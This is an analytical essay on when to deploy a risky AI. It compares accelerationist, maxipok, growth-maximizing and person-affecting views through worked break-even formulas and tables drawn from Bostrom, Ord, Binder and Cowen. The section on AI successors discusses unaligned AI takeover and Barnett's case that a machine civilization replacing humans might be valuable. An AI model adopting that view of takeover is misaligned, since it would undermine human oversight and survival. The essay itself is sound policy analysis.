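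Fortune asked in response about the lives that AI might end. If deaths caused by delay count as murder, deaths caused by haste seem to count too, so the fair comparison is between the number of deaths from each. For the laboratory that can reduce its AI's risk from 5% to 1% by waiting ten years, deploying at once adds 4% × 8 billion = 320 million expected deaths, counting only people alive today. About 600 million people would die of all causes during those ten years. Andreessen's conclusion therefore holds if the AI would prevent more than about 53% of all deaths from the day it arrived. Ending only car crashes, which kill about 12 million people in ten years, would not be enough.

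Andreessen predicts that our descendants "will live in the stars", but his argument about medicine doesn't depend on this, so doubts about a vast future don't weaken it. But leaving out the far future also opens the argument to an objection from the impersonal view, on which the present generation is a tiny part of what a catastrophe would destroy.

His energy plans imply more expansion than he describes. He wants to raise everyone to the American level of energy use and then multiply it by a thousand. Americans use roughly 10 kilowatts each, so eight billion people at a thousand times that rate would use 8 × 10¹⁶ watts. That is K = 1.09 on the Kardashev index and equals nearly half the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Nearly all of that power would end up as heat, so growth on this scale would probably have to move into space.

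### Restrictions that outlast their reasons

Accelerationists have a stronger argument than any of these, and it applies even if you take the danger seriously. It starts from the observation that people notice the harm a new technology does more than the harm done by preventing one. If a new technology kills someone, people can identify the victim and blame the regulator who approved it, whereas if a rule prevents a cure from being invented, the patients who die never learn that they could have lived, and nobody blames the regulator. Frédéric Bastiat, a nineteenth-century economist and one of Andreessen's "patron saints", is famous for this contrast between what is seen and what is not seen.

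Restrictions are hard to undo, partly because people can see the harm a reckless approval causes but not the benefits an excessive ban prevents. The agency that enforces a ban and the firms it shields from competition also have reasons to keep it. As a result, a delay meant to last ten years could easily last fifty.

Andreessen's main example is nuclear power. He recalls that President Nixon called in 1973 for 1,000 nuclear plants by 2000, which the United States never built. Andreessen considers the failure to deploy nuclear power widely "perhaps the most catastrophic mistake" Western society has made in his lifetime. He blames the precautionary principle, which broadly holds that people should restrain a technology until they have good evidence that it is safe. He overstates the case when he says that the principle's inventors wanted to stop nuclear power, since it is usually traced to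 West German policy on air pollution. High construction costs and cheap fossil fuels also held reactors back, though France built enough of them to supply most of its electricity. The example supports the claim that one country can forgo a useful technology for half a century, but it doesn't show that regulation alone was responsible or that the whole world would do the same.

This possibility changes the calculation for anyone who counts the lives of existing people. Suppose the laboratory's ten-year delay has a one in four chance of lasting fifty years instead. The expected delay is then twenty years, during which about 1.2 billion people would die. To justify immediate deployment, the AI would only have to prevent a little over a quarter of those deaths, down from more than half.

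By Bostrom's calculation, a fifty-year delay is still negligible compared with four percentage points of risk. He would worry only about the chance that the ban never ends. The accelerationist's best argument is therefore strongest for people who care mainly about the present generation or who think a permanent ban is a realistic possibility. Concern about permanence also counts against acceleration, because extinction is irreversible, whereas people can repeal even a deeply entrenched law.

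### What accelerationists have argued since 2025

Verdon still wants to speed AI up, but he now warns of a catastrophe too. In 2022 he and bayeslord mentioned the corruption of central authorities only as one weakness of top-down control. On Manifold he said that "the greatest danger" is a large gap in AI power, which would let one company or country predict and dominate everyone else. He fears that stopping AI would require a world government with control over "every ounce of compute". In his view, such a government would attract people who want power for its own sake, and its AI could manipulate the public into agreeing to anything. Verdon said he would rather die than see this happen.

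A world tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow might well count as an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition, so Verdon is weighing one risk against another here, as maxipok calls for. To prevent such a tyranny, he wants to spread AI as widely as possible, above all through open-source models that anyone can download and run. This would make it harder for anyone to seize control, but it would also give many more people dangerous abilities. If any one of them could cause a global disaster, the total risk would grow with their number.

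Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, shares the worry about concentrated power but draws a more cautious conclusion. In March 2026 he debated Verdon, arguing for "d/acc" (defensive or decentralized acceleration). *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (a16z crypto, 2026) summarizes his position as "accelerate, but carefully, or risk losing control" and Verdon's as "progress is the only path forward".

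Some accelerationists now say that AI makes humanity safer overall. The Last Invention's *The Accelerationists* (2025), a podcast episode with Verdon and the entrepreneur Reid Hoffman, presents the argument that AI adds new dangers to humanity's portfolio of risks but reduces the total risk by protecting against others. Economists have tried to model whether growth tends to lower risk in this way.

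In the Hsu interview, Verdon gave the example of an asteroid that would wipe out a stagnant civilization but that an accelerated one could deflect. This is a sound objection to giving up technology for good, but it has almost no bearing on a short delay, because an impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs happens roughly once in 100 million years. Waiting ten years would add a risk of about one in ten million, compared with the four percentage points that the laboratory could remove. The portfolio argument depends on larger and more urgent dangers, such as engineered pandemics, and on an AI that would reduce them.

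Andreessen's circle has changed its message less. Horowitz and Andreessen (2026) re-released their 2023 conversation about the manifesto on New Year's Day. Ben Horowitz, who co-founded the investment firm a16z with Andreessen, has also attacked regulation on principle. *Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz, Diamandis and colleagues, 2026), a conversation about whether anyone can or should pause AI, discusses how he told a Biden administration official that regulating AI means regulating mathematics. The comparison highlights how hard enforcement would be, but governments already regulate many things that equations can describe, including explosives, by controlling materials and actions.

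These speakers have money at stake. Horowitz and Andreessen invest in technology companies, and Verdon founded Extropic, which, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, is developing computer hardware for generative AI. Their arguments could still be correct, but their financial interest is a reason to look for independent support for their claim that the danger is small.

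Some people who don't share the accelerationists' goals also oppose a pause. In *Press Play To Continue*, Leicht argues that even someone who cares only about catastrophic risk should oppose one, because the versions governments are most likely to adopt would set safety back. His argument depends on whether a pause would reduce the danger, not on how valuable growth is.

Others have begun to argue for slowing down on accelerationist grounds. In *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, published in September 2026, the writer Venkatesh Rao argues for pacing the most advanced AI under the motto "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI", treating caution as a means to speed. A growth maximizer who looks far enough ahead can agree, because an AI accident that destroyed public trust, or brought on the lasting restrictions that Andreessen fears, could reduce growth more than a few years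 of careful work would.

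## Does growth maximization itself justify accepting a risk of extinction?

Rao defends caution as a way to go faster. People who value growth for itself have a more basic reason to be careful, because a civilization stops growing when it ends. If they want civilization to capture as much energy as possible over its whole history, extinction destroys as large a share of what they want as it does for someone who wants as many happy lives as possible. Wanting growth is therefore not enough to justify a 5% risk of catastrophe. Accelerationists who accept such a risk must also believe something else, for example that the danger is tiny or that the machines that replaced us would continue the growth.

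### The break-even in energy

Verdon and bayeslord's *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* contains no estimate of how much energy would be lost through a delay or an extinction. The calculation here is a reconstruction that replaces lives with energy in the earlier break-even between safety and delay.

If a mature civilization captures *P* watts, a delay of *d* years loses *Pd* of energy. If the delay also lowers the probability of extinction by Δ*p* and the energy sources stay usable for *T* years, the expected gain is Δ*p* × *PT*. *P* cancels, as the value of the lives did, so the break-even delay is again *d* = Δ*p* × *T*. If the sources stay usable for a billion years, lowering the probability of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of 10 million years.

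The stars of the Virgo Supercluster give off 10³⁹ watts, so the ten-year delay in the laboratory example would lose about 3 × 10⁴⁷ joules. Lowering the risk by four percentage points would add about 1.3 × 10⁵⁴ joules in expectation, again four million times as much. At its present rate, humanity would use only 6 × 10²¹ joules in those ten years, so even a large boost to today's economy barely affects the calculation.

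A growth maximizer can less easily avoid this conclusion than someone who cares about welfare. Someone who cares about welfare can take a person-affecting view, but a growth maximizer has to count energy captured in a million years even though nobody alive today will use it. Verdon and bayeslord also say they want to "maintain the very special state of matter that is life and intelligence itself", which extinction would end.

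### A high growth rate or a large total

Accelerationists could object that they want fast growth, which is a different goal from a large total in the distant future. The two goals can conflict. For example, one economy might grow by 10% a year for 50 years and then destroy itself, while another grows by 2% a year and survives. The first is ahead for as long as it exists and ends up 117 times its original size. The second takes about 160 years to produce more in total, and its lead keeps growing after that.

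Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* measures the value of the future as the area under a curve of the value humanity realizes at each moment. If the curve shows energy use instead, its slope today is the current growth rate and the area under it is the total energy used over time. Most accelerationist policies concern the current growth rate, but a civilization among the stars matters for its effect on the total.

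The difference matters because exponential growth has to level off. An economy growing 2% a year would be about 400 million times larger after 1,000 years. If humanity's energy use grew at that rate, it would equal the Sun's output in about 1,550 years and the combined output of every star in our supercluster in about 3,000. But light takes roughly 100 million years to cross the supercluster, so no civilization could expand fast enough to sustain that growth.

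Once a civilization uses all the stars within its reach, it can grow only as fast as it can travel. A sphere that expands at a constant speed increases in volume with the cube of time, so its yearly growth rate is three divided by the number of years it has been expanding. After 10,000 years, that is 0.03%. People might keep getting more value out of each joule, but not forever. Growth of 2% a year for 10,000 years would multiply an economy by 10⁸⁶, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

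Faster growth therefore mainly brings the plateau forward. At 3% a year instead of 2%, humanity would reach the Sun's output after about 1,040 years, some 500 years sooner. If the plateau then lasts until a billion years from now, reaching it 500 years sooner would justify an added extinction risk of only about one in two million, even though growth would have been 50% faster for a thousand years.

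Someone who values growth itself, rather than the energy it eventually provides, still gains little from faster growth unless earlier doublings count for more. Today's energy use would reach the output of the whole supercluster after about 85 doublings, however fast they happen. Faster growth completes those doublings sooner, while extinction prevents all that remain.

### What a head start is worth

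In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord asked what would happen if a burst of faster progress put every part of civilization, including its science, economy and moral norms, one year ahead. He found that the answer depends on how humanity ends.

A made-up example with a five-year future shows why. The numbers are the quality of life in each year.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Total |
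|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress as usual | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 15 |
| A year ahead, same end date | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 20 |
| A year ahead, and the end comes a year sooner | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 14 |

If progress is advanced by a year and the end date is fixed, people skip one year at today's quality and gain a year at the final, much higher quality. The end date would be fixed if civilization lasted until the Sun burned out or an asteroid struck. But if progress itself brings on the end, for instance through a weapon that destroys humanity soon after its invention, the end also comes a year earlier. People then skip a year at today's quality and gain nothing. Ord shows that this always lowers both the total and the average up to the original end date, because the new curve is the old one with its first year removed.

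A permanent speed-up makes the outcome worse if humanity's own progress would cause its end. If humanity developed twice as fast, it would reach the same levels of development but have half as long to enjoy each one.

Ord says he is not arguing that progress is bad, and he doesn't try to settle which kind of ending is more likely. He thinks economists have overlooked the problem because their models usually assume that progress continues forever. In those models, advancing progress is always a gain, because there is no ending that could also come a year sooner.

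He also suggests a way to rescue the case for progress. If the final years are ten times as good as the present ones, a 10% chance that the end date is fixed makes a head start worthwhile, because a one in ten chance of gaining ten units balances the certain loss of one. For the growth maximizer, a much smaller chance would do. A civilization that used the Sun's whole output would capture 20 trillion times as much energy a year as humanity does now, so a one in 20 trillion chance of a fixed end date would be enough.

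This makes a strong case for advancing *all* progress by a year, but it doesn't apply to the laboratory. In Ord's thought experiment, safety research moves forward along with everything else, so humanity is no less prepared when it meets a dangerous invention. If the laboratory skips its ten years of safety work, the AI arrives early without that preparation. The loss is four percentage points of the entire future, which is far more than one missing year at today's level.

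Ord warns supporters of growth that "differential progress", which means advancing some kinds of progress relative to others, may not favour what they want to speed up. If advancing everything were harmful but advancing some parts were good, the remaining parts would have to be worse than average. He thinks these could include technology and the economy, while moral and institutional progress might be worth speeding up. Ord also sees little to gain from using progress to lengthen the future by protecting us from natural disasters, because humanity has survived about 2,000 centuries and the fossil record suggests that the natural risk of extinction is below one in 1,000 per century.

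### How small would the danger have to be?

An accelerationist who wants the largest total could still deploy at once if the danger were negligible. By the break-even formula, this means the laboratory should deploy now only if waiting ten years would lower the risk by less than one in 100 million. The chance of an asteroid impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs is about ten times higher than that over the same period.

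Suppose someone puts the extinction risk from the AI at only 1% and thinks ten years of work would remove a hundredth of that risk. The reduction would still be 10,000 times larger than needed to justify the delay. Nobody has evidence that could support near-perfect confidence in an untried technology.

It is more plausible that waiting wouldn't reduce the risk, however large it is. For example, safety researchers might make no progress until they have the finished system to study. If so, followers of maxipok should also go ahead, because this premise is about how AI development works, not what is valuable.

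Doubting that waiting would help doesn't justify haste either. If there is a 90% chance that the extra work would achieve nothing and a 10% chance that it would remove four percentage points of risk, the expected reduction is 0.4 points, which is worth a delay of four million years. An accelerationist has to argue that waiting is at least as likely to make things worse by a similar amount. Verdon makes this kind of argument when he warns of a tyranny set up to enforce a pause.

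### Counting only the next few centuries

The growth maximizer's choice is very different if only near-term growth counts. Suppose the AI would raise the growth of energy use from 2% to 10% a year. From the end of a ten-year wait until growth levels off, an economy that had deployed the AI at the start would be about 2.1 times as large as one that had waited. To maximize the expected size of the economy in a hundred years, the laboratory should therefore deploy now even if the risk of extinction were as high as 53% now and only 1% after the wait.

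This extreme risk tolerance comes from compounding growth and disappears when the compounding stops. If energy use levels off at the Sun's output, the economy that deploys now reaches that level after about 320 years, and the one that waits reaches it eight years later. Deploying now then gains eight years' worth of energy instead of a permanent twofold lead. With the laboratory's risks of 5% and 1%, deploying now and waiting yield the same total expected energy over about the next 500 years. A growth maximizer should therefore wait only if it looks further ahead than that.

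Five hundred years is a long time for a government or an investor, but very short on the scale of the Kardashev future. Accelerationists might defend the shorter view because they care mostly about people alive now, as in Andreessen's argument about medicine, or because they think predictions beyond a few centuries are worthless. But they can't consistently cite a civilization among the stars to show how much is at stake and then leave out the period in which it would exist.

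### If AI successors count as success

The remaining premise is that growth could continue after humanity's extinction. Verdon and bayeslord have no special attachment to biological life, so they might regard an AI civilization that replaced humans and spread through the galaxy as a success. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Barnett (2024) makes the most detailed argument for taking this possibility seriously on welfare grounds. "Unaligned" AIs are systems that do not share human preferences.

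Barnett starts by distinguishing an AI takeover from an asteroid impact, which might leave nobody from Earth in the universe. After a takeover, the AIs would probably build a civilization of their own, and a total utilitarian has to count their lives too. The takeover then replaces one vast future with another, whereas Bostrom's 2003 calculation compared a vast future with an empty one.

Whether the second future has value depends largely on whether the AIs would be conscious. Barnett argues that consciousness is probably not rare, since many people think both humans and octopuses have it, although their last common ancestor was a very primitive flatworm. Several leading theories also explain consciousness by how a mind processes information, and machines could process information in the same way. Utilitarians who care about satisfied preferences might not require consciousness.

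The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, whom Barnett quotes, doubts that we should be so happy with whatever our successors choose to do. He thinks people who are relaxed about it compare AIs to children, when they could just as well compare them to corporations. A machine version of PepsiCo might spread across the universe pursuing some equivalent of profit, and could capture any amount of energy without creating much that anyone has reason to value.

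Barnett answers that beings with arbitrary goals can still have good lives. A person who longs for a luxury watch gets real satisfaction from owning one, and an AI might get the same satisfaction from paperclips. He also expects AIs to pick up many human ideas about value because they learn largely from human data. He grants, though, that they could understand these ideas without sharing them.

He is equally sceptical about the future humans would create if they kept control. Few people are total utilitarians, and he expects most of the wealth to go towards consumption by people already alive. Whether the machines serving them were conscious would depend mainly on whether conscious or unconscious machines were cheaper to run. A commenter on Barnett's post objected that the kind of beings matters more than their number, and that humans who reflect on their values are more likely to end up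 with aims the commenter would endorse. The commenter added that the richest people already devote large shares of their wealth to what they describe as altruism.

The disagreement fits into the break-even formula with one extra term. Let *f* be the expected value of an AI civilization as a fraction of the value of the human-led future it would replace. A takeover then loses only 1 − *f* of the total, so the longest delay worth accepting is

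*d* = Δ*p* × (1 − *f*) × *T*

The table applies this to the laboratory's four percentage points, assuming a billion usable years and that every catastrophe would be a takeover.

| Expected value of the AI civilization, relative to the human-led one | Longest delay worth accepting |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 million years |
| Half | 20 million years |
| 99% | 400,000 years |
| Equal | None |

Assigning substantial value to AI successors therefore makes little difference unless their civilization would be worth almost exactly as much as ours, or more. If it had a 50% chance of being as valuable as ours and a 50% chance of being worthless, the laboratory should still be willing to wait 20 million years. If it had a higher expected value than ours, a utilitarian would have reason to welcome the takeover, and waiting to prevent it would be a mistake.

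Barnett sees considerations on both sides and concludes that alignment work is plausibly about neutral for total utilitarians. If he is right, the vast future at stake is no longer a reason to wait, but it isn't a reason to hurry either, because a few years of delay would still be a negligible loss. He opposes a long pause because people alive now would miss the benefits of advanced AI. He thinks human extinction would be terrible mainly because everyone alive would die, but not far worse than billions of people dying of old age over several decades.

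Someone who counts only energy can set *f* close to one far more easily, since the aims that worry Christiano do not reduce energy use. But the AI must still survive the catastrophe. It might help a terrorist release an engineered virus, then stop working when nobody was left to run the power stations. If just 1% of the catastrophes that the laboratory could prevent left no expanding civilization behind, preventing them would still justify a delay of 400,000 years. The premise therefore supports haste only for those who are almost certain that the machines would keep expanding, or who expect them to do so better than we would.

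### Cowen's sustainable growth

The economist Tyler Cowen has defended growth maximization without wanting more risk. In *The Case for the Longer Term*, Cowen (2019) summarized the rule from his 2018 book *Stubborn Attachments* as an attachment to only two things, sustainable economic growth and absolute human rights. Under this rule, societies should maximize sustainable growth without violating those rights.

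Much of his reasoning would appeal to accelerationists, and his essay ends with the words "economic growth, full steam ahead". He argues that compound growth has enormous effects, and calculates that if the United States had grown one percentage point more slowly each year from 1870 to 1990, it would have been no richer than Mexico by the end. He also holds that the well-being of future people should count in full, however far in the future they live.

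But Cowen means more by growth than output or energy use. He adjusts gross domestic product for leisure, the environment and other things people value, and he wants the growth to last. In Conversations with Tyler's *Rob Wiblin interviews Tyler on Stubborn Attachments (BONUS)* (2018), Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, asked him why he focused on raising the growth rate and not on keeping it from falling to zero. Cowen answered that growth heading for zero is "knocked out of the box". He also said that earlier drafts of the book had contained much more on existential risk. He said he cut that material because other books had covered the subject, and that he still stood by the ideas.

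In Cato Unbound's *What Happens When We Risk Civilization Itself* (2019), the economist Eli Dourado tested how strict this requirement is with a hypothetical gamble that has a 50% chance of immediately tripling the world's wealth and a 50% chance of destroying civilization. The gamble raises expected wealth by half, but he thought Cowen would refuse it. The plateau gives even a pure growth maximizer a reason to refuse. At 2% growth a year, wealth triples in about 55 years anyway, so the gamble accepts a 50% chance of losing the entire future in exchange for a 50% chance of a 55-year head start.

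A gamble that raised the plateau would be harder for a growth maximizer to turn down. Cowen (2019), in *Replies on Civilization, Existential Risks, and Utility*, considered playing double or nothing with the galaxy, with a 51% chance of winning. Someone maximizing the expected total would accept, since the bet is worth 1.02 galaxies on average, and would accept again after every win. The chance of having anything left after ten rounds is about one in 840.

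Cowen would refuse the bet, and wrote that he puts "special weight on the costs of extinction" instead of maximizing the expected value of civilization. A follower of maxipok would also refuse, because a single galaxy is an OK outcome and the bet adds a 49% chance of losing it. On this point, Cowen is closer to Bostrom than to a strict growth maximizer.

He reaches that position with a much smaller future in mind. He told Wiblin that his most likely scenario was about ten billion people living on Earth for centuries, but not for 50,000 years. If civilization had only 300 years left, the laboratory's four percentage points would be worth a delay of 12 years, so the decision would be close without the special weight. However, the calculation depends on the *expected* length of the future, which can be far longer than the most likely length. A 1% chance of lasting a billion years makes the expected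 length at least ten million years.

Cowen believes that growth and safety seldom conflict in practice. Poor societies are easier to conquer and less able to cope with drought, and better institutions improve both growth and stability. Wiblin accepted that stagnation would be dangerous, but doubted that raising growth from 4% to 8% would make a country any more stable. Ord similarly argues that if the world is most stable when it grows by 3–5% a year, this supports faster growth at 2%, but perhaps not at 5%.

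*Book Review* (2019), on the blog Noahpinion, suggests that Cowen's premises support basic research and green technology more than the usual free-market programme. It also repeats Wiblin's point that reducing existential risk would raise the expected value of the long-term future. Cowen's rule could thus support the kind of selective progress that Bostrom and Ord recommend.

Growth and safety conflict in the laboratory's case, and Cowen acknowledged that his book offers no solution for such conflicts. The rights in his rule might forbid a company to risk everyone's life without their consent, but he deliberately left the scope of those rights open. He also never said how much special weight extinction should get, so the laboratory cannot use his rule to work out how many years of growth to give up for each percentage-point reduction in extinction risk.

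## How long would each rule wait before deploying a risky AI?

Cowen never specified how many years of growth a percentage point of safety is worth. We have also assumed so far that the laboratory must either deploy now or wait exactly ten years, whereas real developers could stop waiting at any point. Safety work tends to remove less danger each year as the danger shrinks, so eventually another year of it is no longer worth the delay. A short formula gives that stopping point for any rule, once we know how much each year of waiting loses under that rule.

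### When another year stops being worth it

Let *p* be the probability that the AI causes a catastrophe if its builders deploy it today. Safety work continuously reduces *p* at a rate of *kp* per year. Each year of delay also removes a fraction *h* of the value of a successful outcome.

Waiting raises the chance of success by *kp* a year. It also loses a fraction *h* of what success is worth, but only in the cases where deployment would have succeeded, which have probability 1 − *p*. Waiting is therefore worthwhile as long as *kp* is larger than *h*(1 − *p*), and it stops being worthwhile when the two are equal:

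*kp* = *h*(1 − *p*), and therefore *p* = *h* / (*h* + *k*)

This value of *p* is the risk tolerance. Builders who start with a higher risk *p*₀ should wait until the risk has fallen to that level, which takes

*t* = ln(*p*₀ / tolerance) / *k* years

where ln is the natural logarithm. If the risk is already below the tolerance, they should deploy at once.

Damon Binder published a model with this logic in 2021. He weighed "state risk", the danger of staying in a vulnerable situation, against "transition risk", the danger of the step that would end it. His *h* is the yearly chance that something else destroys civilization first. Binder's approach gives the best time to stop waiting, whereas the earlier break-even between safety and delay gave the longest delay that a fixed reduction in risk could justify.

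### One AI under several costs of waiting

The table applies the formula to a hypothetical AI that would have a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe if deployed today. Safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, so *k* is about 0.105. The figures are illustrative, not published estimates.

| What counts as lost with each year of delay | *h* | Risk tolerance | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
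| One year of a billion-year future | One in a billion | About one in 100 million | About 150 years |
| Safety from a background risk of 0.1% a year | 0.001 | 0.9% | 22 years |
| Safety from a background risk of 1% a year | 0.01 | 8.7% | 16 months |
| Only the arrival date matters | Unlimited | Any risk | None |

The first row follows the expected-value argument behind maxipok and assumes that nothing else threatens civilization. Even then, the wait ends after about 150 years. The size of the cosmic loss makes little difference because the wait depends on the logarithm of *h*. Making *h* ten times smaller adds only about 22 years. With Ord's figure of one part in 5.5 billion for the galaxies lost each year, the wait is about 170 years.

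Someone who applied maxipok literally would count only the background risk. If that risk were zero, their tolerance would also be zero, and they would wait forever while the AI kept getting safer. But never deploying it might mean permanent stagnation, which would itself be a catastrophe, so the literal rule gives a sensible answer only if there is some background risk or some chance that the delay becomes permanent.

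With a background risk of 0.1% a year, the chance of an OK outcome is 90% if the builders deploy now and 95.6% if they wait ten years. It peaks at 96.9% after 22 years, then falls slowly to 95.9% after 40. Most of the benefit of waiting therefore comes in the first ten years, and missing the best date by a few years does little harm.

Misjudging the background risk has a larger effect. Suppose the builders believe this risk is 0.1% a year and wait 22 years, but it is really 1%. Their chance of an OK outcome is then about 79%, which is worse than the 90% they would have had by deploying immediately. If they make the opposite mistake and deploy after 16 months, their chance is about 91%, when it could have been almost 97%. Two people who both follow maxipok can therefore differ by two decades on when to deploy because they disagree about the risk of pandemics and nuclear war.

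If a safe AI removed only half of a 1% yearly background risk, only that half would count towards *h*, and the wait would grow from 16 months to about seven and a half years. If natural disasters were the only background risk, the wait would be about 66 years, using Ord's upper limit for natural extinction risk of one in 1,000 per century.

Growth maximization can match almost any row of the table, depending on what is maximized. A growth maximizer who wants the most energy over a billion years has the same *h* as the first row and waits just as long. Another might care only about the size of the economy a century from now. If the AI would raise yearly growth from 2% to 10%, each year of delay makes that economy about 7% smaller. This growth maximizer's tolerance is then about 42%, so they deploy now. One who ranks plans only by how early the AI arrives will accept any risk, because a catastrophe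 doesn't change the arrival date.

Binder also pointed out that individual decision-makers may have a higher *h* than humanity does. A government that fears a nuclear attack might put its own chance of destruction at 1% a year, even if the risk to civilization is only 0.1%. It would accept an 8.7% risk from AI when humanity should accept no more than 0.9%. If several governments or companies can deploy a risky AI, the one with the most to lose by waiting is likely to go first.

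### Bostrom's calculation for people alive today

Most earlier work on this question took the impersonal view. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), published twenty-three years after his *Astronomical Waste*, instead works out the best launch date for people who already exist. He rejects the comparison of superintelligence to Russian roulette and prefers "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal", where the condition is ordinary mortality.

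His first model compares launching now with never launching. He takes the average person to have 40 years left, since global life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. If superintelligence goes well, he assumes that medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That is about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. With a probability *x* that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy if

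(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, and therefore *x* < 97%

The threshold depends heavily on the promised medicine. If people gained only 20 extra years, it would be 33%.

It would be a mistake to read 97% as the risk that existing people should accept in practice, because they can also launch later. Bostrom adds that possibility in an appendix. With *m*₀ for the yearly risk of death before launch and *m*₁ for the risk after a successful one, the tolerance is

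(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *k*)

Here *m*₀ is 1/40, or 2.5% a year, and *m*₁ is 1/1,400. The tolerance for the invented AI is about 19%. The AI's 10% risk is already below that, so existing people should launch it now.

This is almost the same formula as before, with a person's yearly chance of dying in place of *h*. The formula subtracts *m*₁ because the years people live before the launch also have value. If safety work achieved nothing, *k* would be zero and the formula would give 97% again, so the first model is a special case of the second.

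Maxipok thus recommends waiting 22 years to deploy the same AI if the background risk is 0.1% a year, while the interests of existing people favor deploying it immediately. In this example, a typical person is 25 times more likely to die in a given year than civilization is to end.

Slower safety progress widens the gap between the two rules. If an AI carried a 50% risk that fell by 1% of its current level each year, the best choice under Bostrom's formula would still be to launch immediately, because most people alive today would die before the work achieved much. Under maxipok, with the same background risk as before, the best wait would be about 170 years. Very fast progress also keeps the wait short for existing people, since the risk soon becomes small. From the same 50% start, their best wait is 9.4 years if safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, and 1.7 years if it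 removes 90%.

One reader called the figure of 1,400 years arbitrary, but a higher one would barely change the result. If people could expect to live a million years, the tolerance in the 10% case would rise only from 18.6% to 19.2%. However, if superintelligence extended the average person's remaining life only from 40 to 60 years, the tolerance would drop to about 6% and the best wait would be around four years. The argument for launching at once therefore doesn't require immortality, but it does depend on medicine that greatly extends life.

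Individuals can also differ widely from the average. By the same formula, an 80-year-old with ten years left should accept a risk of up to 48%, while a 20-year-old with 60 years left should accept only 13%. Bostrom notes that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch than the healthy and comfortable. He argues that the best date for society as a whole also moves earlier if society gives extra weight to the worst off, as "prioritarians" think it should.

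The risk in Bostrom's models is also narrower than the one in maxipok. He counts only the probability that AI causes human extinction, and he thinks it far from certain that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone. If machines took control and permanently ended humanity's prospects but left people alive, that would be an existential catastrophe under maxipok but would not add to the risk in Bostrom's models. Someone could therefore assign a higher probability to maxipok's catastrophe than to Bostrom's, which would move the two launch dates even further apart.

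None of this replaces the argument in *Astronomical Waste*, because *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* shows what follows if only existing people count (the person-affecting view). Bostrom has not published the corresponding models for everyone who might ever live. He leaves that impersonal analysis for future work, and he writes in the note that opens the version on the online forum LessWrong that it "might never get done". He also told a commenter there that he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting view is correct, or that he endorses it all things considered.

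### Discounting and risk aversion

Many people discount future benefits, caring less about a benefit the further off it is. Discounting favoured speed in the laboratory's case, because nearly all the value came after deployment, but it favours caution in Bostrom's simplest model. In that model, the AI makes life longer but no better, and most of the added years are centuries away. Someone who discounts those years cares mainly about the next few decades, which a failed launch would take away.

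At his middle discount rate of 3% a year, which many economists would consider ordinary, the tolerance for the invented AI falls from 19% to 15%. Discounting has a much larger effect on the choice between launching now and never launching. With mortality included, 40 expected years of life are worth about 18 years at that rate and 1,400 are worth about 33, so the threshold falls from 97% to 44%.

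The effect reverses if life after a successful launch is much better as well as longer. Delay then postpones something that people want soon. If life were twice as good after the launch, the tolerance at the same discount rate would be about 25%. It can't rise without limit, though. However wonderful the new life is, Bostrom shows that the tolerance never exceeds

(*m*₀ + ρ) / (*m*₀ + ρ + *k*)

where ρ is the discount rate. This is *h* / (*h* + *k*) again, with *h* equal to mortality plus discounting. In the 10% case the limit is about 34%. Even an infinite prize doesn't justify taking a larger risk today if people will probably live long enough to try at better odds.

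Most people are also averse to gambling with their lives. Bostrom observes that few would accept a coin flip that doubled their remaining years on heads and killed them on tails, even if heads came with an added bonus. He models this by making each extra year of life worth somewhat less than the one before, at a rate taken from research in health economics. Suppose the risk from launching an AI starts at 20%, safety work removes a tenth of the risk each year, and life after a successful launch is twice as good. The best choice would be to launch at once if people were not risk-averse, but risk-averse people should wait a little over a year, until the risk is about 18%.

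This is a small change for such a serious gamble. Even with the strongest aversion he tried, the same wait was only 1.9 years. The health research concerned ordinary human lifespans, so how well it predicts what people would give up for a chance at a thousand years is uncertain.

### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

So far, safety work has progressed at a constant rate. Bostrom thinks the rate will jump once developers have a finished system to study. Until then, researchers have to guess which methods will work on it. Once they have the system, they can test it, change it and use it to help with their work. He expects progress to slow again after they have solved the easier problems.

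He therefore divides the wait into two phases. Phase 1 lasts until AGI is technically ready to deploy, and Phase 2 is any deliberate pause after that. The table shows one of his schedules for Phase 2. The last column is calculated for an AI whose risk is 10% when the pause begins.

| Stage of the pause | Length | Yearly reduction in risk | Risk at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very rapid progress | 0.3 years | 70% | 7.0% |
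| Fast progress | 1 year | 25% | 5.2% |
| Slower progress | 5 years | 5% | 4.0% |
| Very slow progress | No end | 2% | Falls gradually |

The first four months or so of the pause remove three percentage points of risk, as much as the following six years. By Bostrom's basic formula, existing people should wait through that first stage and then deploy, at a risk of 7%. Under maxipok with a background risk of 0.1% a year, the pause should last 6.3 years and end at a risk of 4%, because progress in the final stage is too slow to justify more exposure to the background risk. If safety improved at a constant rate, the pause under maxipok would instead last 22 years and end at a risk below 1%. If only the cosmic loss counted, the pause would last nearly 700 years.

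Bostrom's own results, which account for discounting, better lives and risk aversion, put the best pause on this schedule at 3.6 months if the risk starts at 5%, 1.3 years if it starts at 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80% or more. The same lengths recur because each pause ends when safety progress suddenly slows.

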